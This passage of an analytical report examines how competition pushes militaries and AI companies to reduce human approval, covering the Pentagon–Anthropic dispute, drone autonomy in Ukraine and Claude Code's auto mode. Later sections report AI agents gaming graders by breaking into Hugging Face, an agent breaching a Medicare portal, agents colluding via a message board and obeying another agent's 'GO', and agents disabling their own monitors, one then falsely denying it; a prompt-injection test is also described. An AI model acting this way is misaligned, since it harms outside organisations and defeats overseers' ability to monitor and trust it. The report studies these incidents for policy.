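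Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command on 30 September 2026. He said the lesson of Ukraine was the need for a system built to adapt quickly, rather than the merit of one type of drone (Vincent, 2026, *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command*). Under an internal memo dated 30 November, the command is to begin operating on 1 October 2027. Establishing it fully requires legislation, but the officials in charge wrote that if Congress does not act, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

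The command's name suggests more delegation to machines than its approved mission does. The command is to build "scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities" quickly and win "the cost exchange", meaning the enemy should have to spend more to stop the drones than the United States spends to send them. A pilot on the ground can control an unmanned aircraft throughout its flight. The competition is over price and quantity, and it threatens human approval only if the drones come to outnumber the people available to direct them.

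### The dispute with Anthropic

The "any lawful use" clause brought the Pentagon into conflict with Anthropic, whose AI model Claude was the first of its kind on the department's classified networks. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the main facts, most of which neither side disputes.

Anthropic's terms for military users had always prohibited two things, "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare". They allowed many other uses, including offensive cyber operations and foreign intelligence analysis. At first, officials did not treat the two prohibitions as a security problem. They gave the company a Top Secret clearance after 18 months of checks and, in July 2025, an agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". The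 company dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

The January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, made the quarrel worse. American forces used Claude in the raid through Anthropic's partner Palantir. A senior official claimed in Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir about this use in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied having discussed specific operations with the Pentagon or, except on technical matters, with its partners. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later assured the Pentagon that the company did not object to Claude's use in the raid.

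On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept. If Amodei refused, Hegseth would declare Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and shut it out of military work, or might use the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply it, to obtain Claude without the limits. Together, the threats implied that Anthropic was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March.

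Fortune's *Pentagon brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026) suggested that the Pentagon and Anthropic might define "autonomous" differently, which may explain some of their disagreement. Hours before Amodei's refusal, the Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, denied any wish to develop "autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement", the German broadcaster DW reported, yet the Pentagon would not sign a contract that ruled such weapons out. Parnell's denial is compatible with weapons that have a human out of the loop, because a commander who studies a valley and then sends in munitions to find their own targets is still involved. Anthropic's spokesperson complained that the Pentagon's last compromise came with legal wording that would let it ignore the safeguards "at will".

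### The arguments on each side

The Pentagon's main argument is that a company should not control military decisions. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". AFPI, a policy institute allied with the Trump administration, argues more carefully that a company may criticise the government and turn down its business, but cannot expect to become part of military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". Voters can remove a president but cannot remove a company's chief executive.

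The official who spoke to Axios also made a practical argument. He or she thought it unworkable to negotiate individual uses, because many cases fall between clearly allowed and clearly forbidden, and feared that Claude might unexpectedly block something. Michael stated in court papers that Anthropic had proposed at a December meeting that the Pentagon phone it in real time to request exceptions. A commander could hardly depend on that in the middle of an operation. Claude had already refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when the public health agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

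Anthropic argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that the company knew the model's failures better than the customer did. It maintains that its two exceptions concern broad types of use and that operational decisions are for the military. Amodei had offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. The limits existed only in the contract, because Anthropic could not see what military users asked Claude or switch off a model it had delivered.

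The accountability argument is a good reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, which Anthropic never disputed it could do, but a much weaker reason to declare a supplier dangerous. Anthropic's reliability argument justifies only a temporary ban. Since Amodei believes autonomous weapons may one day be critical for national defence, Anthropic needs to say what evidence would persuade it to lift the ban.

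### What the courts have decided

Hegseth had used two laws, and the courts have so far reached opposite results on them. On 27 August 2026 Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic. The older law covers the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or subvert a military system, and Lin found that Anthropic did not fit that description. She also found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. Her evidence included the Defense Production Act threat and an email Michael sent Amodei the day after the designation. The email said of the contract talks that "we are very close here", which suggests that Michael did not regard the company as a saboteur.

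In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation. The judges weighed financial harm to one company against the prospect of courts managing how the Pentagon obtains AI "during an active military conflict", according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The designation rests on a 2018 law that covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product so that it stops working. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the majority as saying that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic argued that it had no remote switch, but the majority replied that the company shapes each new version of Claude by training and that the Pentagon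 has to keep updating. Judge Gregory Katsas, who wrote the opinion, was troubled by the prospect of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

These rulings can both stand, and the appeals court said it had "no quarrel" with Lin's reading of the narrower law. But Lin thought the government was retaliating for criticism, while the appeals court thought it was responding to a refused contract term. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it probably would grant the rehearing.

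### What the competitors agreed to

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon as the Pentagon was breaking with Anthropic. The contract permits "all lawful purposes", but a clause OpenAI has published bars its system from directing autonomous weapons by itself wherever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The blogger drew337494, in *Perfectly Transparent*, calls this a commitment to "not-quite prohibiting" such uses.

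The criticism looks fair, because the human judgment that Directive 3000.09 requires can end with the decision to deploy a weapon, and the clause does not apply where no rule demands human control. The Pentagon can also rewrite its own policy. OpenAI believes the contract locks in the rules in force when it signed, but *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?* (Howard and Versweyveld, 2026) argues from the published wording and American contract law that this appears to be wrong.

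OpenAI's technical limits may restrict military use of its models more than its legal ones. According to *Our agreement with the Department of War*, the models run only in the cloud, not on devices in the field, and OpenAI operates its own safety software to check that the Pentagon respects the limits. A drone that has lost its radio link cannot use a model in a distant data centre, so the cloud restriction keeps OpenAI's models out of weapons that operate without a connection. It offers less protection against the software Bondar and Mande worry about, which runs on servers and assigns targets to many weapons at once.

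Google's agreement with the Pentagon reportedly allows "any lawful government purpose". According to press reports cited by Fudan University, it states that the Pentagon should not use Google's AI in autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision and control, but gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. By 1 May 2026, eight companies, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX, had agreed to supply classified networks for "lawful operational use". The Pentagon said it wanted several suppliers to avoid depending on one. According to the Fudan analysis, having several suppliers also means that no single company's rules matter much.

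### Can a supplier's limits survive?

At their meeting in February, Hegseth called Amodei's concerns "understandable" but told him that the Pentagon "had many other vendors to choose from" who had never raised them. This is direct evidence that competition among suppliers weakened the limits. The threat was slightly weaker than it sounded, since the official who spoke to Axios earlier that month had conceded that Claude would be hard to replace because the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government work. Anthropic still did not get its two exceptions, despite this small technical lead.

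The market explains only part of what happened, though. A customer who just preferred other terms would have let the contract go. The government added a penalty that Anthropic says has cost it billions of dollars, and this also changed the choice facing every other supplier. Judge Karen Henderson, dissenting in the appeals court, described the position of Anthropic's likely replacement: "Agree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". A supplier might give in to such a threat even if it had no competitors, because the buyer itself is punishing restraint, whereas in the two-player game restraint is risky because a rival may gain from it.

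A company can therefore withhold its own product from a use it opposes, if it can bear the consequences, but it cannot prevent that use when other companies will sell to the military. Its refusal would be effective if no other company had a good enough model or if the main suppliers all held to the same terms. There are faint signs of agreement among the suppliers. Both OpenAI and Google wanted some wording on autonomous weapons, and employees of the two companies, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. But each company negotiated alone, so the Pentagon did not have to deal with them as a group.

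It is also unclear how much the dispute has changed military operations. As of April, the Congressional Research Service knew of no public evidence that the Pentagon was using Claude or any comparable model inside an autonomous weapon. The dispute was about what the Pentagon would be permitted to do in the future. Military rivalry was a real but indirect cause. Hegseth cited the AI race when he demanded the clause, but he did not point to any enemy weapon that made it necessary.

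### Why jamming rewards drones that finish alone

In Ukraine, enemy jamming creates pressure to automate the steering of attack drones. The pilot of a small attack drone relies on radio to receive video from its camera and send back steering commands. A jammer drowns out these signals by transmitting noise on the same frequencies. If the link fails a few hundred metres from a moving vehicle, the pilot can no longer correct the drone's course and will probably miss. Software can prevent this by locking onto the target while the pilot still has a picture, then steering by the camera image alone.

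Such drones are now common on both sides, according to Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don’t exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, which is based on more than a dozen interviews with developers, soldiers and analysts. Ukrainian drones can also navigate without satellite signals by comparing the ground below with stored images. As with the Bumblebee, a person still picks the target, and the drone flies itself where jamming blocks the person's control.

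Jamming creates a reason to let drones find their own targets only if it cuts the link before the pilot has found one. The drone must then search for a target itself or return without attacking. There are also other remedies, such as drones controlled through a trailing fibre-optic cable, which jamming does not affect, though the cable has drawbacks. Jamming therefore explains very well why drones complete attacks without a pilot's control, but it only partly explains why anyone would want them to start attacks that way.

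Ukraine is also short of soldiers, and one drone developer for its National Guard expects autonomy to let a single operator direct strikes on several targets at once. Greater autonomy can help protect drone pilots, whom Russia hunts, because the drones can take off from farther away. Kempkey and colleagues had these conditions in mind when they suggested that human approval might disappear because there are too few people to give it.

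In the two-player game, a side that keeps human approval suffers only if its rival delegates. But a jammer makes approval less useful even if every enemy drone still has a pilot, so much of the pressure to delegate would remain even if both armies promised not to. The link between military rivalry and delegation is better established here than in Washington, because one can trace it from the enemy's jammer to the drone's software.

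The same article also describes obstacles to delegation. An officer in Ukraine's drone forces reported that AI-assisted drones regularly missed targets that human pilots could see. Russian crews repainted their aircraft and laid tyres on them to confuse image recognition. Better cameras and processors would help, but they add cost and weight to drones that their owners expect to lose. Some interviewees feared that drones would attack their own side. In the game's terms, *c* is still high for a drone that searches for targets by itself and much lower for one that follows a target a person has chosen.

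### The report from Chasiv Yar

Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a test of ten drones around the middle of 2024 near Chasiv Yar, a contested town in eastern Ukraine. If this account is accurate, drones in what it calls "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers whom no person had selected. The test became public only on 10 June 2026.

The only source for this account is Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a drone developer with an interest in what people believe drones can do. Ukraine's official position is that it fields no system able to select and engage targets without human involvement, and that it prohibits AI in the final stage of an interception. The second claim is hard to reconcile with the widespread use of drones that lock on to and pursue targets by themselves, unless Ukraine interprets the prohibition narrowly. Both Kokhanovskyy's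 account and the official denial are therefore weak evidence. Outsiders may never learn which is true, because drones that cut their links may leave no video or operator's log.

Even if the account is true, it shows less about competition than it seems to. The drones reportedly cut their own communications, so jamming did not force them to act alone that day. Even if the test succeeded, it did not quickly lead to general use. In an interview published long after the supposed test, Kateryna Stepanenko, an analyst at the Institute for the Study of War, a US research group, told Euromaidan Press that automatic decision-making was still missing on both sides.

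Small Wars Journal warns instead that states may adapt to a claim like this before anyone has established whether it is true. It predicts that the first country to normalize fully autonomous killing will put pressure on others to follow, including those that would rather keep a person involved in the decision.

### Russian and Chinese programmes

Russia has disclosed little about its military AI since 2022. Euromaidan Press reports that several bodies linked to the defence ministry are working on it, including the ERA Institute, subsidiaries of the state arms company Rostec and Southern Federal University. Stepanenko says that operators still choose the target, but that the drones are increasingly able to pursue it. Merlin Hipp, whose German company works with Ukraine, says, based on data from Russian ZALA loitering munitions, that their AI is improving steadily. Hipp sells a competing system,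 and even if the AI is getting better at recognising targets, a person may still choose among them.

The V2U and the drone that struck Zaporizhzhia in July 2026 point towards greater independence. They also show that one country's drones can be at different stages of autonomy, with thousands that wait for an operator's choice and a few that do not. Russia is particularly good at concentrating resources on whatever works and producing it in large numbers, as it did with fibre-optic drones, so its small number of autonomous weapons may soon grow. Valeriy Zaluzhnyi, formerly Ukraine's top commander, has said that Ukraine must win the race for autonomy by 2027, a view that gives any commander who shares it a strong reason to accept more accidents.

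Much less evidence connects China's conduct to these changes. Euromaidan Press reports that China, like the United States, is spending billions on autonomous weapons, but spending does not show what the weapons may do without approval. According to Rosen, Chinese state-affiliated commentators took the Anthropic dispute as a sign that the American AI industry is unstable, and as confirmation that China gains from "military-civil fusion", its policy of joining civilian technology to military needs. If they are right about their own system, a Chinese company would find it hard to refuse its army's requests.

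An American official could use that as an argument for overriding Anthropic, because a rival whose suppliers never refuse can adopt new models without a dispute. But this is an advantage in procurement, and a Chinese army that had it might still require human approval for every strike. If the United States is hurrying mainly because of China, as Rosen believes, then the case for giving up human approval depends on whether Chinese commanders have given it up, and boasts about military-civil fusion do not show whether they have.

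## How competition between AI companies changes the supervision of agents

The companies that supply the Pentagon also sell AI agents to ordinary businesses, where waiting for human approval makes a product slower. Software is the largest market so far. It accounted for nearly half of the actions customers' agents took through Anthropic's public interface, according to the company's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026).

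Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that approval requests from Claude Code, the company's coding agent, required developers to make dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day. Customers can easily compare how much work each company's product finishes, and Anthropic tells them that teams using automatic approval complete about 25% more pull requests, which are proposed changes to a program's code. OpenAI's rival product, Codex, also has a mode in which software reviews the agent's actions and another that gives the agent full access.

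AI companies also use these agents for their own work. Anthropic's staff run Claude Code with automatic approval by default. Between August and December 2025, their interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A company that slows its agents may therefore slow its own research as well as its sales.

Even a monopolist would have a reason to ask for fewer approvals, because customers dislike stopping to click "approve". Competition adds the risk that they will leave for another product. The market also differs from the two-player game because both companies can delegate without both ending up worse off. If software catches more of an agent's mistakes than a tired user does, both companies and their customers could gain from having the software do the checking instead.

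### From asking first to standing permission

Claude Code used to ask users for permission before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* says these requests led to "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Users could avoid the requests by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage, but they had to configure the sandbox for each new capability. They could also turn the requests off altogether, which Anthropic considers unsafe in most situations. As a compromise, many wrote rules that gave the agent standing permission for certain types of command.

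Since 14 August 2026, new sessions on Anthropic's individual and team plans have started in "auto mode" unless the user or an administrator had chosen another setting. In this mode, software called a classifier checks each step and blocks those that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment. The agent then looks for a safer way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the agent goes back to asking for approval. In October, Anthropic announced the same default for most of its Claude apps.

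The user can still approve a plan before the agent starts and review the finished code afterwards. At Nuro, a self-driving technology company, agents do research overnight and engineers review the resulting code in the morning. If the agents can delete data or contact other computers during that time, the review comes too late to stop them. In an unwatched session in auto mode, an automated system approves the agent's actions, and no human is involved until the agent stops to ask.

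### How often users approve and interrupt

Anthropic's February study covers late 2025 and early 2026. Among people who had used Claude Code fewer than 50 times, about 20% of sessions ran with every action approved automatically, compared with over 40% among those with 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns (a turn is the agent's work from when it starts until it stops), compared with 5% for people who had used it about ten times.

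Anthropic concludes that experienced users replace approval with active monitoring. This is plausible, but users' reasons for interrupting agents only partly support it. Claude classified a sample of 500,000 interruptions by reason. In 32%, users were supplying missing technical context or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping a dangerous action is not among the common reasons, so most of these users seem to have been directing the work rather than guarding against harm.

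The median unattended stretch lasted 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. The rise was steady, with no jumps when new models came out, which suggests that better models were not the only cause.

Anthropic also examined 998,481 actions by agents that its customers had built. About 73% seemed to involve a person in some way. The share fell from 87% for the simplest tasks to 67% for the most complex, which have more steps to approve. These figures are upper limits, because Claude classified the actions and sometimes misclassified them as involving a person.

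By August, Anthropic had more direct evidence about user approval. Users agreed to 97% of Claude Code's requests to take an action, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. But users rejected 39% of the plans Claude showed them, perhaps because plans come up less often and are easier to judge than single commands.

Anthropic hired 1,053 testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through, a clearly dangerous command replaced one of the routine approval requests. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more requests. Combining the testers' decisions with auto mode would have stopped 943 commands, six more than auto mode alone.

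The test probably favoured the machine, because the testers had no code of their own to lose and a developer in charge of a live database might read more carefully. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result. Its evidence from real use also favours the machine but is weaker. Among sessions that its safety systems flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so their tasks may have differed.

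A better check can also encourage people to take more risks, as in the model by Stafford and colleagues. The testers let through 910 dangerous commands and auto mode let through 116. At these rates, agents in auto mode would have to attempt almost eight times as many dangerous commands before more got through than with the testers. That is a wide margin for ordinary coding, but not for actions that could do great damage even once. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

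### What the figures cannot show about motive

A 97% approval rate has several possible explanations. Most of the requests may have been safe, as Anthropic thinks likely. Users may have been careless, learned to trust the agent, or had a deadline to meet. Their employers may have been afraid of falling behind a competitor. The data don't include users' reasons for approving requests. Anthropic later analysed about 400,000 sessions from some 235,000 people, but more sessions of the same kind cannot show which explanation is right. A researcher would need to compare similar teams under stronger and weaker competitive pressure.

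The figures are also harder to interpret because manual approval stopped being the default for many users in August 2026. Any later rise in unattended work will partly reflect Anthropic's decision to change the default.

Companies' actions are slightly better evidence of motive than users' clicks. Gusto, which makes payroll software, adopted auto mode because constant requests were pushing its engineers to turn off the checks entirely. That problem of convenience could arise without any rival. But Anthropic's announcement of the new default included a comparison with Codex. Trajectory Labs, a testing company that Anthropic commissioned, tried to hijack agents by planting malicious instructions in material they would read. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex's automatic review mode.

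Companies evidently compete on safety as well as speed, and the simplest models of a race leave out competition on safety. But Anthropic's comparison provides little evidence about auto mode itself, because only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against the same Claude models without any checks. OpenAI had also updated its reviewing software by the time Anthropic published the results.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

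In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had given the agents a set of cybersecurity exercises called ExploitGym and had meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), written by two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and a researcher from the AI safety group Redwood Research. It found that about 1,200 agents had communicated on an improvised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack.

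Many of the agents had exercises that were impossible to solve as written. They began looking for a way to deceive the grading software, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the grading worked. They ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). They also broke into part of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI detected this on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face announced an intrusion, and acknowledged its part on 21 July.

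Some evidence points to haste. An OpenAI team noticed the message board in late May. On 27 June, after a security alert, staff found agents using such a board and decided to let the evaluation continue. After an outage in early July, OpenAI repaired the affected system and resumed its cybersecurity tests. But OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the July decision to poor communication, because the people handling the outage did not know how much the agents had been communicating. None of these accounts shows that a competitor's schedule affected the decision. Anthropic and Meta have since reported that their models also hacked real systems during testing. Competitive pressure across the industry could explain this, but so could similar training methods.

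Poor design is a better explanation. OpenAI had left off many of the safeguards it gives customers because it wanted to measure what the models could do. In later tests, the customer version of the setup could make agents more than 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. OpenAI also had software that monitors agents' written reasoning, but did not run it on the original tests. OpenAI estimates that the current version of this software would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. The exercises also contributed. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 exercises, and these 198 made up 93% of the exercises that agents discussed on the board.

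The agents' own conduct still matters, because an impossible exercise does not force anyone to attack another company. Agents recognised in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. Over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board joined in, though a few agents refused. Their conduct is hard to separate from their design, since OpenAI found that it had rewarded similar behaviour in training. OpenAI had "trained" the model mainly responsible "to be highly persistent and diligent in its work", according to the company's technical report, quoted by CyberScoop. Customers with long tasks also want persistence, so competition could encourage the same trait in products.

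Engadget's *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach* treats the incident as essentially a failure of safeguards. Researchers cited in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) think better security controls alone will not prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Both views are reasonable, since the missing safeguards would probably have stopped this attack but would have to work every time against agents that keep trying. The evidence about conduct also has a weakness. With six days to analyse a huge volume of records, Wijk and colleagues relied heavily on AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

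Humans could not practically approve each step, because OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. A rule telling agents to seek approval would not have been enough either. One agent stopped because it doubted that it should run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, but it continued after another agent wrote "GO" on a message board, which it treated as authorisation. Automated review looks more promising, because OpenAI's reviewing software flagged many of the dangerous actions when the company later ran it on records of the incident.

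OpenAI responded by pausing some training and requiring its monitoring software on all training and tests in which its stronger models use tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should now halt the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The company eventually wants these shutdowns to happen automatically, without waiting for a person.

### The breach of the Medicare portal

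*OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent entered Australian government systems on 18 June and obtained public and non-public files from a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI discovered this only in mid-August, during a review prompted by the later Hugging Face incident.

OpenAI then waited until 10 September, 84 days after the breach, to email a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), staff read the email the next day, told Australia's cyber intelligence agency on 15 September and first asked OpenAI for details on 22 September. OpenAI has acknowledged that it should have shared its early findings sooner, and it apologised for both the breach and its response in *How we will do better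 for Australia* (2026). According to Pearlman's *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026), the company's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, appeared before a parliamentary inquiry in Sydney on 6 October and described new measures to prevent a repeat.

*OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the breach happened while OpenAI was training an internal model without the safeguards of its public products. This again points to poor design. The agent's conduct is harder to judge because there is no independent study of its reasoning like the one on Hugging Face. Haste might explain why OpenAI trained the model with fewer safeguards, but there is no direct evidence for that, and haste does not explain the slow notification.

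A person could easily have refused a request to enter a government system without authorisation. It is harder to make sure that the agent has to ask, since training can involve far too many actions for people to read. A later audit found the breach, but only about two months afterwards, when the agent already had the files.

### Agents that weakened their own monitoring

In October, OpenAI disclosed two cases of its own agents disabling safeguards inside the company. On 3 October, an agent switched off security alerts while repairing a testing system. Three days later, another agent removed its own monitor while copying code from a different project, then told the programmer it had not. Both agents were doing routine coding, according to Zorz's *OpenAI's coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026). The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors*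 (2026) adds that OpenAI had seen several other cases of agents launching software with monitoring off.

OpenAI does not know whether the agents were following instructions too zealously or tending to avoid monitoring. The agent that switched off the alerts had been told not to send messages on the workplace chat app, so it may have applied that order too broadly. The false denial is harder to explain as zeal. It is the best evidence in these cases that the model's conduct was at fault, although an agent can also misreport its work by mistake. Whatever the cause, the system's design let agents change the monitoring meant to catch their errors. Nothing in these accounts suggests that haste contributed.

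The agents here were doing ordinary jobs for people who could have been asked to approve each step. Such approval might still have failed, because a change that turns off an alert can look like a routine edit, and the paid testers missed most of the clearly dangerous commands. It would be more reliable to have a separate rule that no agent can alter monitoring without approval from someone responsible for security. Asking the agent afterwards is a poor substitute, since one of these agents gave a false answer.

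### Should anyone build fully autonomous agents?

According to Anthropic's summary of their 2025 paper, Mitchell and colleagues argued that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents because risk rises with autonomy. The premise is plausible because people can't correct a decision beforehand once they hand it over, and one error can lead to another when an agent makes many decisions.

That premise alone doesn't justify a ban. The extra risk must also outweigh what people gain from the last step to full autonomy, and safeguards other than a human must be unable to reduce that risk enough. The test with paid testers counts against relying on a human for every step, since software stopped far more of the dangerous commands than people did. The ban's scope depends on what "fully autonomous" means. If the term includes a coding agent that works overnight supervised by a classifier, the ban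 would cover products that companies already use.

The main alternative is to supervise agents more closely when the stakes are higher. In its February study, Anthropic had Claude score agents' actions from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. Sending meeting reminders scored 7.6 for autonomy and 1.7 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible. Anthropic therefore opposes laws that would require approval of every action, which it expects to "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". People might also review requests more carefully if there were fewer of them, as the 39% rejection rate for plans suggests.

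But 0.8% of nearly a million actions is still about 8,000. The stakes are also hard to know in advance. OpenAI thought it had isolated the agents that attacked Hugging Face, and the agents that weakened their monitoring had ordinary coding jobs. In each case the agents' own actions raised the stakes. Supervision should therefore depend on what an agent can reach and change, not only on its assigned task.

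Someone also has to decide how high the stakes are, and an AI company has a commercial reason to rate them low. Hugging Face and Services Australia were harmed by tests they had no say in, which is the externality from the two-player game. The experts surveyed by Saeri and colleagues saw a similar mismatch across AI risks in general. They judged users and the public the most vulnerable, but assigned the most responsibility to general-purpose AI developers and to governments and other rule-makers.

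Graded supervision is the better policy for work that people can easily undo, because a ban on full autonomy would prevent a lot of harmless activity. The case for a ban is much stronger for agents that can alter their own monitoring or enter other organisations' systems. Developers can withhold those two powers without requiring a person to approve every line of code.

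## What speed and productivity autonomous systems deliver

The pressure to delegate depends on how much a side gains by being faster, which was an assumption in the two-player game. Figures from war and software development give some idea of the gain's size, though people who quote them often combine three different gains. AI can shorten the analysis before a decision, let each person handle more cases, and save the time spent on human approval, but only the last of these requires giving up that approval.

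### A worked example

Suppose a targeting team takes 58 minutes to find a target, identify it and choose a weapon, and a commander then takes 2 minutes to approve the strike. Removing the approval step would shorten the cycle by only about 3%, from 60 minutes to 58.

Software now cuts the analysis from 58 minutes to 1, which shortens the whole cycle from 60 minutes to 3. The commander still takes 2 minutes to approve, but approval now makes up 67% of the cycle, so the commander looks like the obstacle. Removing approval would make the cycle three times as fast but save only 2 minutes, compared with the 57 minutes the software has already saved with a person still in the loop.

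The 2 minutes saved by dropping approval matter only if the target stays within reach for more than 1 minute and less than 3. A truck that stops for ten minutes escapes the old cycle, but the team can hit it whether they take 3 minutes with approval or 1 minute without.

Large numbers of targets create a separate problem. If the software proposes one every minute and the commander needs 2 minutes to review each, 30 of the 60 proposals are still waiting after an hour, and reviewing them will take another hour. A second approver would solve this without delegating approval to the software. A commander without one may instead spend 1 minute on each target, which keeps a human in the loop but halves the time to consider each one.

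### Twenty people in place of two thousand

The best-known productivity figure for military AI concerns Maven, the Pentagon's targeting software. *Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) reported that the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, using Maven and about 20 people, had matched the performance of the cell that handled urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war. Many regard that cell, which had more than 2,000 staff, as the most efficient in American military history.

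The research team interviewed members of the corps, Pentagon officials and contractors between June 2023 and February 2024, and watched one exercise. Many of the interviewees had helped develop the system and had reason to think well of it. The corps also achieved its result in exercises that began with simulations and ended with live fire at practice targets, whereas the 2003 cell faced a real enemy. AI accounts for only part of the gain. Maven also gives army units easy access to satellite data and replaces a manual chain of requests with a digital one, which ordinary software could do.

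*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites Probasco's study for the further claim that Maven cut the time needed for accurate targeting by a factor of 100. The staffing ratio is also 100 to 1, so the two figures are easy to confuse. A cell that matches its predecessor's output with a hundredth of the staff is far more productive per person, but not necessarily faster.

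There is less evidence about speed alone. According to C4ISRNET, a defence news site, Cogbill, an Army general, said that users of the system could now complete a digital "target pass" in under one minute. The pass is one step of the kill chain, and its time does not include how long an officer needs to decide whether the target is lawful.

Army leaders hoped to reach 1,000 targeting decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. At 2 minutes each, that would take at least 33 approvers working without a break. If 20 people shared the work and did nothing else, each decision would get 72 seconds. Maven's workflow still sends each strike request up the chain of command for approval, so the reported staff savings did not come from removing that step. But the goal of 1,000 decisions an hour would put approvers under the same pressure as in the worked example.

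### The tempo of the Iran campaign

The United States and Israel began bombing Iran on 28 February 2026. General Dan Caine, the most senior American officer, said in a briefing that US forces had struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours (Iran Watch, *Secretary of War Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs*, 2026). He later put the total at more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, according to Lopez's article for the Pentagon, *Epic Fury quelled for now, objectives accomplished, U.S. forces remain ready* (2026).

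The British defence institute RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes the first day's claimed tempo as "unachievable by humans alone". Caine gave a reason to doubt this when he told reporters that the operation followed months, and in some cases years, of planning against this set of targets. The first day's tempo therefore mostly measures how many aircraft and missiles the United States could send against a list it had already prepared.

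The pace soon fell. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the campaign, counted more than 1,250 targets struck in the first 48 hours, according to WDEF's *U.S. struck more than 1,250 targets in first 48 hours*. CENTCOM's *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 13 Days* (2026) puts the total at about 6,000, and its *Operation Epic Fury Fact Sheet The First 29 Days* (2026) puts it above 11,000. These rounded totals imply about 460 targets a day in the first 13 days, 310 a day in the next 16 and 220 a day in the last nine. Software that finds targets faster did not prevent the decline, although Iran may have had fewer targets left.

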